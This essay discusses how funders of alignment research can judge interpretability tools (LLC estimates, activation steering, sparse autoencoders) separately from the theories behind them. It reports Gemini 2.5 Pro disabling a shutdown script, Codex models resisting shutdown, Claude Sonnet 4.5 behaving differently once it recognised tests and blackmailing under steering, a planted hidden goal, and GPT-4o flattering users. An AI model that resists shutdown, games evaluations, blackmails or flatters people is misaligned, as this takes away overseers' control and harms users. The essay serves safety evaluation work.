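# How to judge a useful research tool separately from the theory that motivated it

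## What a working tool does and does not settle

AI alignment is the branch of research that tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of this research produces tools, which include methods, measurements and software for looking inside an AI system or changing how it behaves. Many of these tools began with a theory about how such systems learn or how they store what they have learned. Researchers built what the theory led them to expect would work, and it did. People can then easily conclude that the theory is right because the method it suggested works, though they seldom spell out this argument.

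The last step does not follow, as searing a steak shows. Seared steak tastes better because high heat causes chemical reactions that brown the surface. Many cooks sear meat because they have heard that the crust seals in the juices, but a seared steak loses at least as much juice as an unseared one. Their method works even though their theory is false, and they could taste steaks for decades without discovering the error. Weighing seared and unseared steaks before and after cooking would reveal it in an evening.

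A research tool here means anything researchers can use and test without accepting the theory that motivated it. The motivating theory is the set of claims that led the tool's makers to build it or expect it to work.

Philosophers of science have long argued about the same inference. Scientific realists hold that the success of the best theories would be a miracle if those theories were not at least roughly true. In 1981, Larry Laudan replied with a list of once-successful theories whose central objects do not exist, such as the ether (a medium for light), caloric (a fluid of heat) and phlogiston (a substance released by burning). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* describes this dispute and also notes, in the realists' favor, that theories often succeed well beyond the purposes for which people built them, which is hard to attribute to luck. A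 working tool can therefore be evidence for its theory, but the evidence is weaker if the tool was likely to work anyway. Searing, for example, would brown meat whether or not the theory behind it were true, so the browning does little to support that theory.

### Three kinds of credit

A funder looking at a successful tool can make three separate judgments, and each of them justifies paying for something different.

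Instrumental value is what the tool lets people do, compared with the best simple alternative and for its cost. It justifies spending on the tool itself: engineering, maintenance, larger trials, teaching people to use it. Nobody needs to believe the theory for this. Cardinal Bellarmine was content to treat Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy as a useful instrument for getting the observations right, while Galileo held that the planets really do go round the sun. The two could have used the same tables. (Galileo was right, of course, which is worth remembering: declining to infer a theory from its usefulness is no argument that the theory is false.)

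Theoretical vindication is evidence, beyond the tool's success, that the motivating theory is true. It justifies funding work to extend the theory and relying on the theory where nobody has tried the tool. The second is the bigger commitment. If a plan for keeping a future AI system safe assumes that the theory holds for that system, good results from the tool on today's systems are not enough. Someone must have tested the theory's own claims in cases where rival theories predict something different.

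Heuristic credit is the credit a theory deserves for leading people to a useful idea, whether or not the theory is true. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn included something similar, which he called fecundity, among the values that guide scientists in choosing between theories. He meant the capacity to suggest new questions and lines of research. Heuristic credit justifies a modest investment in the next idea from the same source, such as some exploratory funding or a year of a researcher's time. The size of the investment should depend on the record. One good tool from a dozen attempts justifies less than three from four, and a theory deserves less credit for a tool that other groups reached without it. Even a very good record is not a reason to rely on the theory's claims.

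### Three tools and their theories

Three cases from alignment research show how the judgment of a tool can differ from the judgment of the theory that motivated it. All three involve neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters little by little to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training examples. When a trained network processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce its answer.

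The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a trained network is. Two networks can have the same low loss, but almost any small change to the first one's parameters makes its loss worse, while many changes to the second one's hardly matter. The second network is simpler and has a lower LLC. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025) defined the measure for neural networks and proposed a way to estimate it that scales to large ones. The idea comes from singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of Bayesian learning (learning as the updating of probabilities on evidence) in models where many parameter settings give the same function. The podcast episode AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) introduces SLT as broad enough to cover deep neural networks. LLC estimates do change when something happens in training.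 For instance, *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) reports that they track the point at which a network begins to handle examples it has not seen. Some researchers have taken results like this as evidence that SLT describes real networks. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob admires the measurements but rejects this inference, arguing that the experiments need only general links between statistics and thermodynamics and that none of them depends on the approximation special to SLT.

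Activation steering changes a network's behaviour by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to its activations while it runs. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used this technique on language models. For example, they could run a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", subtract the second set of activations from the first, and add the difference while the model completed another sentence. The completions became more affectionate. The technique grew out of experiments on a small maze-solving network. Those experiments were prompted by shard theory, the view that training gives agents many context-dependent motivations rather than one fixed objective. The theory combines many claims. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* repeats one commentator's list of nine main theses, including that people can reliably shape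 an agent's final values by changing its schedule of rewards. Some proponents have taken success at steering as a sign that networks really do contain motivations of the kind the theory describes. The method's first name, "algebraic value editing", already assumed that the vector edits values. Its developers later dropped that name as too theory-laden, as they explain in *actadd steering language models without optimization*, and chose "activation addition", which describes only what the user does.

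Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to make a network's activations readable. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron, one entry in a small language model's activations, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Examining such a network one neuron at a time therefore explains little. According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons respond to such a mix because networks store more features (meaningful properties of the input) than they have dimensions, as directions that are rarely active together. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that the entries match the features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a commercial model of the AI company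 Anthropic, and presents learning a dictionary as the natural thing to try for anyone who believes that networks represent concepts as directions and pack them in superposition. Bricken and colleagues wrote that their results had left them more confident in some version of the hypothesis. Smith, who works on SAEs, thinks they can be useful, but warns in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that finding many readable features does not show that a network consists only of readable features. A plan to list every feature and check each one for danger seems to need that stronger claim.

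The tie between theory and tool is different in each case. SLT defines the quantity that the LLC estimator estimates. The superposition hypothesis gives a reason to expect that a large dictionary of rarely active entries exists. Shard theory led people to run an experiment, but the procedure itself doesn't use the theory. We should therefore not expect a tool's success to be equally strong evidence for its theory in all three cases.

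### When the tool fails

It is also a mistake to take a tool's failure as a refutation of its theory. Laudan's history provides examples of this too. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift fared badly through the first half of the twentieth century, and chemical atomism fared badly in the eighteenth, although continents do move and atoms do exist. Early applications of a correct theory can be poor because the instruments are crude or because some other assumption used in the application is wrong.

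If superposition makes neurons hard to read, one remedy is to build networks without it. Bricken and colleagues tried this by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, in the extreme case only one. This removed superposition as intended, but the neurons still responded to mixtures of unrelated things, so the mistake was in expecting that removing superposition would be enough to make neurons readable.

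They explained the failure with a toy calculation. Take a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, of which exactly one is present at a time. Each feature calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Because training lowers the loss, it favors neurons that respond to more than one feature, with or without superposition.

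Bricken and colleagues seem right to have given up the method and kept the hypothesis that networks use superposition. The experiment refuted a companion assumption, that superposition is the only thing that makes neurons hard to interpret. Someone who took the result as refuting "superposition" would have rejected the wrong claim. The related idea that networks represent features as directions was also challenged. Li and colleagues found a network that appeared to be a counterexample, but Nanda and colleagues then found another interpretation of its features in which they were directions.

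A theory's supporters can blame every failure of a tool on its implementation. One check is to ask what they would have concluded if the tool had worked. If success would have made the theory more probable, failure must make it less probable, though perhaps only slightly.

### Why alignment funders are exposed

People can make these mistakes in any science, but funders of alignment research are more exposed than most because so many of the field's theories are conceptual and hard to test decisively. Some concern AI systems that nobody has built yet, and others rest on terms that nobody has defined precisely. For example, Smith asks whether "dog" is one simple feature or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler still. Without an answer, it is hard to say what result would count against the claim that networks are made of simple features. Some critics of shard theory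 complain that it is only a new way of talking about the old assumption that networks are collections of rules of thumb, and not even a hypothesis.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes work that reviewers can evaluate through experiment and formal methods from what he calls conceptual alignment research, which is harder to evaluate. A tool often belongs to the first kind and the theory behind it to the second. A reviewer can run the tool, look at the plots and see whether other groups have adopted it, but may have little else to look at when evaluating the theory. It is therefore natural to judge the theory by the tool, especially when a grant proposal describes both in the same paragraph.

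The problem will probably grow as AI systems take over more of the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research is full of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and that handing it to AI agents could produce persuasive but badly misleading safety assessments even if no agent sabotages anything. It adds that humans may be unable to evaluate some of the arguments. Reviewers who can't evaluate the arguments will rely even more on whatever visibly works.

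Misplaced credit also affects where researchers and resources go. Smith notes that the success of linear feature finding drew a large share of the talent and resources in its field, and asks researchers to be clear about exactly what they are betting on. Vaintrob worries that people will miss useful work if they look at everything through SLT, though neither Vaintrob nor Smith complains that the tool itself is bad.

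A funder who wants to avoid both errors can take the questions in a fixed order. The first step is to measure the tool against the best simple alternative, because if the tool has no advantage, there is no success for the theory to explain. The second is to find out which of the theory's claims the tool relies on. For steering, this means asking of each of shard theory's theses whether the method would still work without it. The third is to estimate how much more probable the result is if those claims are true than if they are false. The funder decides last, and should state whether the money is for the tool, the theory, or the people who had the idea.

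## Measuring what the tool is worth

A reviewer can measure how useful a tool is without using any of the theory's vocabulary. The reviewer needs a task that can be scored, a simpler method for comparison, an honest count of the resources the tool uses, and test cases chosen by someone other than the developers. A careless choice in any of these can make the tool look better than it is.

### Choosing a task that a critic would accept

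Someone who rejects the theory should still be able to accept the score. Suppose a team announces that its sparse autoencoder has an entry for the idea "this is a test". A critic who doubts that such entries correspond to anything in the network has no reason to be impressed. If the team announces instead that adding a particular vector makes the model blackmail people more often in a staged scenario, the critic can read the transcripts and count. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the company's interpretability team compares two claims much like these and judges the blackmail result the better evidence. (Interpretability researchers try to explain why AI systems behave as they do, often by looking inside them.)

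Reviewers can make the same translation for each of the three tools. The scores in the last column are only examples, and a real trial would need scores suited to the tool's purpose.

| Tool | Score in the theory's terms | Score a critic could accept |
|---|---|---|
| LLC estimator | How closely the estimate matches the quantity that SLT defines | How often it flags a change in the network's behaviour that the loss curve misses |
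| Activation steering | Whether the vector matches one of the network's motivations | How often raters who don't know the method see the intended change, and how much other ability the model loses |
| Sparse autoencoder | How well a few dictionary entries rebuild the activations | How many planted faults an auditor finds with it in a week |

A tool can score better on measures drawn from the theory that motivated it and still be useless. A physician who believed that fevers came from too much blood could measure exactly how much he drained, and get steadily better at draining it, without learning whether his patients recovered.

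The Google DeepMind team had a milder version of this problem. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from a given number of active entries. New designs reduced the error, but nobody knew how small it had to be or what a smaller error would let people do with the tool. In retrospect, the team says the first six months taught it little about whether the method could produce the readable representation it wanted.

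Such scores also can't be used to compare the tool with the simplest baseline, which is asking the model a question in plain English. That method uses no dictionary, so there is no reconstruction error to measure.

### Choosing the baseline and tuning it fairly

For language models, the simple methods include rewriting the prompt, reading the chain of thought (the working the model writes out before answering), training a linear probe (a simple classifier on the activations) and adding a steering vector. Another is the prefill attack, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. It is hard to guess which will work best on a new task, but a tester can try them all in a few days. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, writes in *leogao's shortform* that most techniques look good only when their developers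 have not picked a strong enough baseline.

The DeepMind team found that reading the chain of thought and changing the prompt were a strong baseline when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when a message warned that the machine would shut down before the work was finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers first read the chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about which of two incompatible instructions took priority. They then changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model complied every time. They stopped there without examining the network's internals, because there was nothing left for a more elaborate tool to explain.

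A strong baseline can still lose unfairly if nobody tunes it. Suppose two methods are equally good, and chance moves each measured score by about 2 percentage points (one standard deviation). A team that tries 50 settings of its own method and reports the best can expect a score about 4.5 points too high, because the largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. If the team runs the baseline only once, its own method will appear to lead by about 4.5 points on average.

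Choosing a tool's settings on one set of cases and reporting results on another removes the advantage of settings that happen to suit the test cases. The tool can still have an advantage over the baseline because more time went into finding settings that really are better. The baseline therefore needs the same data, as many tries, and comparable hours from someone skilled in using it, ideally someone who hopes it will win.

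### Counting costs and testing elsewhere

The fairest comparison gives the tool and the baseline the same resources. If the tool takes a hundred hours to build, the person running the baseline also gets a hundred hours, and may use them to collect better data. This matters particularly for sparse autoencoders, because the DeepMind team concluded that researchers who already know what they want to study are usually better off building a dataset for it.

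Papers can easily leave out some of the burdens a tool creates. Google DeepMind points out that each layer of complexity adds another setting to choose, more code, and more places for bugs, and that these burdens grow on the largest models, where every experiment is slow. The same tool can also take much more effort and computing for one group than for another. Once somebody has trained and published a dictionary, using it may be the easiest thing to try. A funder deciding whether to pay for a new dictionary should count the training, but a researcher deciding whether to use an existing one doesn't need to.

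Developers also tend to test their tools on the cases that suggested them. Letting somebody else choose the cases and keep the answers secret avoids this problem. Marks and colleagues did this when they trained a hidden goal into a model and asked researchers who did not know the goal to find it. Even someone who rejects the theory behind a tool can accept the result, because the people who planted the goal know what it is. However, the investigators received a dataset that included some of the suspicious documents used to plant the goal, so a good search through the documents could reveal much about it. It is unclear whether the same approach would succeed on a model that had acquired a bad goal by accident.

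Methods tend to fit any fixed test too closely. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a badly designed benchmark and miss every careful lie. Reviewers should ask for results on a different kind of data from that used in development, and for a list of failures and the conditions in which they occurred. For the clarified shutdown prompt, that list should include the research group Palisade's later finding that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer wording. The prompt remains a good fix for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a reader who saw only the original result would expect it to work more widely than it does.

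### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

The DeepMind team described its own version of this procedure in the December 2025 post. The team had previously aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but was disappointed by its own progress and that of others. Its new aim was to help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) go well, using whatever methods worked.

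The AI systems of most concern don't exist yet, so nobody can test a tool on them. The team therefore starts with what it calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would clearly help with future systems. It then picks a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that tracks progress toward that goal. To check a proxy task, researchers ask whether success on it would make them believe they had moved closer to the North Star. If not, they need another task. The team's third principle, method minimalism, is to try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones only after those have failed.

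The main example is an alignment test that stopped working. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found that the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. The result was therefore weak evidence of what the model would do when it believed the situation was real.

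Here the broad aim is to find out how well aligned future models are. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently when they are being tested. The proxy task is to suppress awareness of being tested in a current model that does act differently. Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best available stand-ins for a future model because it had the problem badly and had developed it without deliberate training.

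Method minimalism then determined what to try. The usual remedy would have been more realistic test data, but such data is hard to make, partly because the model can recognise text that another language model wrote. A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey used activation steering instead. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, explains in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the steering vector was the difference between the model's activations on a prompt such as "you're in a test" and on one about talking to a real user. When the Anthropic team subtracted this vector, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although the DeepMind team says it would have expected them to help.

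The 8% may include bad behaviour that the model would never have shown by itself. The vector might contain something related to misbehaviour as well as the idea of a test, in which case subtracting it could cause misbehaviour. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened, but lists it as something to check. For the same reason, the tester should choose the vector by how well it suppresses awareness of the test, not by how much misbehaviour it produces, since the test is meant to measure misbehaviour. Even this is not quite enough, because Lindsey's team found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, and had to investigate further to understand the difference.

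The example supports method minimalism better than it supports starting from a proxy task. Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model toward believing it was in real use, and noticed that it blackmailed more. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but not especially helpful along the way. The DeepMind team accepts this approach for what it calls exploratory projects, but recommends a time limit. Its own target is two weeks, after which it looks for a task that could show whether it has found anything real.

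### Scoring discovery and performance separately

A tool can be good at suggesting ideas but bad at carrying out a known task, and a single overall score would hide the difference. Nanda reports this pattern for sparse autoencoders, which did well when researchers had no idea why a model was doing something and wanted hypotheses they would not have thought of. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, steering vectors and linear probes worked better.

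Performance uses are simpler to score because the tool's output, such as a warning that a model is lying or a change in the model's behaviour, is itself the product. The reviewer counts the tool's errors on new cases and compares them with the baseline's errors using the same resources. If one type of error matters more, such as a monitor missing a real attack, the reviewer should decide how much extra weight to give it before anyone sees the results.

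When a tool is used for discovery, its output is a hypothesis, and the reviewer should give no credit for it until somebody has checked it by other means. A project supervised by the DeepMind team used sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up. The researchers found entries that seemed to be active only when the model knew facts about the person or thing in question. When they used these entries to steer the model in one direction, it invented answers where it would normally have admitted ignorance, and when they steered it in the other, it said "I don't know" to easy questions. Someone who doubts that the entries are real features can still verify both effects. The result is also more convincing because the search that found the entries did not involve refusals, and many vectors can disrupt a model's refusals if someone looks for them.

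Discovery scores must include the time spent checking false leads. Suppose two groups each spend 40 hours auditing models with planted faults, plus 2 hours checking each hypothesis. The group with the new tool proposes 20 hypotheses, of which 7 are right. The group with simple methods proposes 8, of which 5 are right. Including the checking, the first group spent 80 hours and the second 56, so both needed about 11 hours for each fault they found. The tool may still be worth having if it finds faults that the simple methods would never reveal, so the reviewer should compare which faults each group found as well as how many.

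This distinction also affects how much unreliability a user can tolerate. In May 2026 Anthropic presented natural language autoencoders, which train a language model to translate activations into readable text. Yogesh notes in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that, as the developers themselves report, the translation can describe things that the activations do not contain. If an investigator checks every lead, an invented explanation wastes a few hours. In an automatic monitor that nobody checks, it could cause a false alarm or false reassurance.

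### Objections to judging by tasks

Some researchers disagree with the DeepMind team's approach. The dispute is often described as between pragmatic interpretability, which judges work by measurable tasks, and ambitious interpretability, which seeks to understand networks from the bottom up. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both sides, argues that each is right about something important but also misses something.

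Yogesh objects that judging projects by task scores can lead people to stop asking whether anyone has learned anything. Researchers who look inside networks do extra work but have to compete with methods that avoid it, so the projects that survive are the ones that beat the baseline, whether or not they produced any understanding. The DeepMind team replies that tasks can test understanding directly. For example, if a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply, and anyone can try it. This is a good answer for claims that soon lead to a testable prediction. Yogesh's worry still applies to work whose first testable prediction is years away, though funders can reduce the problem by not treating a poor task score as proof that the theory is wrong.

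In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao defends the ambitious side by arguing that a safety method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning on a new kind of model. Similarly, people who fix software by switching settings until it works cannot tell when it will break again. Gao also denies that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a network's activations with what their explanation predicts and check whether the network still performs well. They can also disable everything outside the circuit (the small set of components that supposedly produces a behaviour) and check whether the behaviour survives. In 2022 the best-known circuit for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in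 models it built to be easier to understand.

These measurements are better than reconstruction error alone because they require the network to keep working. But they measure how complete an explanation is, and its usefulness would have to be shown separately. By Gao's own account, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest versions. One reader replied that full understanding may be impossible, since to be certain of any answer you would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Gao seems right that tests on current models cannot show that a tool will work on very different ones.

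Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers the complaint that interpretability has produced nothing practical. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of attributing a network's decisions to find a better image classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads (parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns) led to better designs for another type of network. Potts also counts a great deal of informal analysis as interpretability, and a definition that broad makes it almost certain that interpretability has helped. The specific examples are more persuasive, but they mainly show that studying networks has been a good source of ideas, which is heuristic credit. Ordinary comparisons with other designs established the instrumental value of the designs that resulted.

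Potts is less satisfied with the record on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users to an extreme degree, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals played no part. In August 2025 Potts still had no safety success story to cite. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, which the DeepMind team described four months later, comes much closer, although the tool that succeeded was among the simplest available.

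Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, raised the broadest objection in a comment under Google DeepMind's post. Ngo argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Predicting a use within ten years would have been harder still. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from less sweeping work. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries and that part of the field should pursue it, but suspects that too many researchers already do because they enjoy it.

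Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, makes a similar case with Galileo's telescope. Galileo showed it to the Venetian senators from a bell tower, where they could see ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau later revised the story after a reader objected that Galileo already found Copernicus's theory compelling and had a question in mind. The senators could not have designed a test that counted those moons toward the telescope's value. But they were right to test it on ships, and they would have been right to refuse the raise if it had shown them nothing.

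## Finding which parts of the theory the tool relies on

A tool rarely depends on every claim in the theory behind it, though people tend to credit the whole theory when the tool beats its baseline. For example, a cook who sears a steak may believe that a very hot pan improves the meat and that it does so by sealing in the juices, but only the first belief affects how the steak turns out. The working parts of a theory are the claims that the tool's success depends on, and the idle parts are those that someone could drop without affecting that success. The tool's success can support the working parts, but the idle parts need other evidence.

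### Successful theories that were false

Philosophers drew this distinction to defend scientific realism against objections from the history of science. The realists' main argument, the miracle argument, comes from Hilary Putnam. In *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, Kyle Stanford (2003) gives the more careful version, that the approximate truth of our theories is the best, and perhaps the only, explanation of their success.

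Laudan's 1981 list, reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, has thirteen entries, including phlogiston, caloric, several kinds of ether, the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humoral theory of medicine and the vital forces of early physiology. Laudan guessed that there were six such theories for every highly successful one whose central objects we still believe in. It is hard to see how anyone could check that ratio, since it depends on what counts as one theory and as success, but the argument doesn't need it. If today's successful theories are roughly true, then the older theories that contradict them were not, yet those theories also succeeded. Success alone, the realist's main reason for believing today's theories, is therefore a poor reason.

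One realist reply defines success more strictly. Psillos (1999), in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, counts a theory as successful only if it made novel predictions, which include predictions of known facts that its makers did not use in building it. Newton's theory of gravity predicted the tides in this way. Psillos also excludes theories from sciences that were still immature. These conditions rule out the humours and perhaps the crystalline spheres, but Psillos admits that caloric and the optical ether meet both.

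Psillos and Philip Kitcher therefore stopped defending whole theories and argued that success supports only the claims that produced it. In Psillos's version, a successful prediction supports a claim if the theory leads to the prediction with that claim but not without it, and no reasonable substitute for the claim is available. A substitute that merely restates the prediction doesn't count.

Timothy Lyons complained that this test is vague about when a substitute must be available. He would instead credit whatever claims scientists actually used. Peter Vickers and Mario Alai have since tightened the test so that a claim gets no credit if it contributed only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough. Their version is easier to apply because the reviewer can look for the weaker claim inside the theory. For example, "heat is an indestructible fluid" implies that no heat disappears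 when hot water mixes with cold, and this weaker claim is all anyone needs to calculate the temperature of the mixture.

### What the caloric theory got right

In the late eighteenth century many chemists and physicists, including Antoine Lavoisier, explained heat as a weightless fluid called caloric. On this theory, a body warmed as it absorbed caloric and cooled as it lost it. Boiling water takes in a lot of heat without getting hotter, which they explained by supposing that the caloric had combined with the water and become latent.

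One of the theory's best successes was a corrected formula for the speed of sound. Sound travels through air as a series of small compressions. Newton's calculation in effect assumed that the air stays at the same temperature throughout, which gives a speed of √(P/ρ), where P is the pressure of the air and ρ its density. At 0 °C and normal pressure this comes to about 280 metres per second, but sound travels at about 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace argued that the compressions happen too fast for heat to escape. The compressed air therefore warms up and pushes back harder, and the formula becomes √(γP/ρ), where γ is the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure divided by the heat needed at constant volume. For air γ is about 1.4, and multiplying 280 by the square root of 1.4 gives 331.

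Laplace thought that compression squeezed latent caloric out of the air. But his calculation depends only on the air warming and the heat having no time to leave, not on whether heat is a fluid, so physicists who came to understand heat as the motion of molecules could keep the formula. Psillos argues that the same holds for the caloric theory's other successes, including Sadi Carnot's explanation of why a certain ideal engine cycle gets the most work out of heat. If he is right, the theory is a poor example for Laudan, because its successes did not come from its false central claim.

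### Judging without hindsight

Stanford objects that this kind of sorting is suspiciously easy in hindsight. A realist today finds the parts of the caloric theory that agree with modern physics, calls them true, and credits the same parts with the theory's success. The two judgments agree because both come from modern physics. To defend the theories we hold now, the realist needs a criterion that people could have applied while the caloric theory was still accepted.

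Scientists have a poor record of judging which parts of their theories are essential. James Clerk Maxwell insisted that his theory of light needed a material ether, because energy travelling between two bodies must be held in some material medium on the way. August Weismann argued that the hereditary material must divide up differently among the cells of a growing embryo, because cells with identical material could never become different tissues. In fact, almost all of those cells have the same genes. Lavoisier wrote in 1785 that one could hardly think about heat without admitting a special fluid. In a companion paper, *No Refuge for Realism*, Stanford adds that Kitcher's criterion would make every claim idle, and that the details of the caloric and ether cases refute Psillos's criterion.

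Psillos answers that scientists do separate the claims their results rely on from the rest at the time, and that Lavoisier, Laplace and Carnot all treated the idea of heat as a material fluid with some suspicion. Lavoisier's statements support both sides. In 1783 he and Laplace described heat both as a fluid and as motion, and declined to choose because their measurements came out the same either way. Two years later he could hardly think about heat without the fluid, but that concerned what he could imagine, while the 1783 statement concerned what the calculations used. Maxwell and Weismann also went wrong by declaring every alternative impossible. A reviewer should therefore read the derivation closely and give little weight to a developer's assurance that nothing else could explain the result.

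Psillos later added that a theory's success is separate from its replacement, so people can study its success before it is replaced. When Einstein worked on gravity, he already accepted that Newton's law explained 531 arcseconds per century of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and he required his own theory to recover that law as a special case. This shows that someone can identify a working part of a theory without knowing the next theory, though a grant panel may find this harder than Einstein did.

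Vickers points out that a realist can answer Laudan by showing only that the false claims were inessential, without saying which claims were essential. Showing that a claim was inessential is much easier. Deriving the result without the claim shows that the result does not need it, and no later discovery will undo the derivation. But someone who fails to derive the result without a claim may only have lacked imagination, as Maxwell did. A reviewer can therefore be fairly confident in calling a claim idle, but should treat any judgment that a claim is working as provisional.

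David Harker proposed instead that we credit the parts of a theory that let it predict what its rivals could not. This rule fits the practice of comparing tools with baselines, but it can still credit a false claim. Joseph Priestley used the phlogiston theory to predict that heating a calx (now called a metal oxide) in hydrogen would turn it into metal. It did, and Harker counts this as a success over the rival oxygen theory. Hricko, in *Comparative success and empirical progress without approximate truth*, argues that four other historical cases are counterexamples to Harker's rule. Beating a rival is good evidence that a theory is useful, but the reviewer still has to ask which claim produced the success.

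### The deletion test

The reviewer first lists the theory's claims, splitting them up so that each could be false on its own. The reviewer then removes one claim and asks whether someone who had never believed it could still derive the method, run it and interpret its results.

Deriving the method means giving a reason to expect it to work, using the remaining claims and ordinary background knowledge. Running it covers every choice the user must make, such as a setting that can only be chosen using the theory. Interpreting it means saying what the output measures, in the sense the user relies on.

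The caloric theory also came with a tool we can examine this way, the ice calorimeter, which Lavoisier and Laplace used to measure heat. They put a hot object in a chamber surrounded by ice, waited for it to cool to freezing point, and weighed the meltwater.

| Claim deleted | Derive the method? | Run it? | Interpret the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat is a material fluid | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an amount of heat |
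| Caloric pushes the particles of a body apart | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The ice gains all the heat that the object loses | No | Yes | No, some heat may have gone elsewhere |
| Melting a gram of ice always takes the same amount of heat | No | Yes | No, twice the water need not mean twice the heat |

The tool does not rely on the first two claims, but as far as anyone can tell it does rely on the last two. The column for running the method doesn't show this, since ice melts regardless of what the user believes. People can likewise run much software for years with a false idea of what it does, so the fact that it runs doesn't show that they understand it.

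Deleting a claim can also remove the reason for believing another. If heat is a fluid, it is natural to think that none of it disappears, so someone who deletes the fluid has to find other support for the third claim. Mixing experiments provide that support, since a kilogram of water at 80 °C and a kilogram at 20 °C settle at about 50 °C when combined if little heat escapes. Without such evidence, the method would still depend on the claim that heat is a fluid. Reviewers should also try deleting claims in pairs. If either of two claims would be enough to justify the method, deleting them one at a time makes both seem unnecessary, although the method needs at least one of them.

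A reviewer can weaken a theory's claims too far. Vickers worried that his own test might leave nothing of a theory except its mathematics, and a reviewer who keeps going will arrive at "the method works on the cases where we tried it". That claim is enough for the result, but it explains nothing and gives no reason to expect success anywhere else. Psillos's condition helps prevent this by requiring the substitute to have some support of its own and some power to explain.

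A tool's success supports a claim it relies on only under conditions like those in which the tool worked. The claim that heat is conserved held inside the calorimeter because no engine was running there, but it is false in general, since heat disappears when a steam engine turns it into work. Similarly, a claim about neural networks may be true enough to support a tool on the networks people tried, but false of others. How much the tool's success should raise a reviewer's confidence in the claim also depends on how likely that success would have been if the claim were false.

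The test is quick when a theory only suggested a method. It takes more care with singular learning theory, which defines the quantity its tool estimates.

### Putting the problem back

Some claims will remain in dispute after the reviewer has done this exercise on paper, usually because the developers call a claim essential and a critic thinks the tool doesn't depend on it. An experimenter can then repeat the exercise on the tool itself. If the tool is supposed to work by creating some condition, the experimenter removes that condition, leaves the rest of the tool unchanged, and checks whether the tool still works.

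If a tool keeps working after an experimenter destroys a condition the theory assumes, the tool didn't need that condition, at least on that task. To draw this conclusion, the experimenter has to show that the condition really was destroyed, since a tool will keep working after a disturbance that is too small to matter. A failure is less informative because the experimenter may have damaged something else at the same time.

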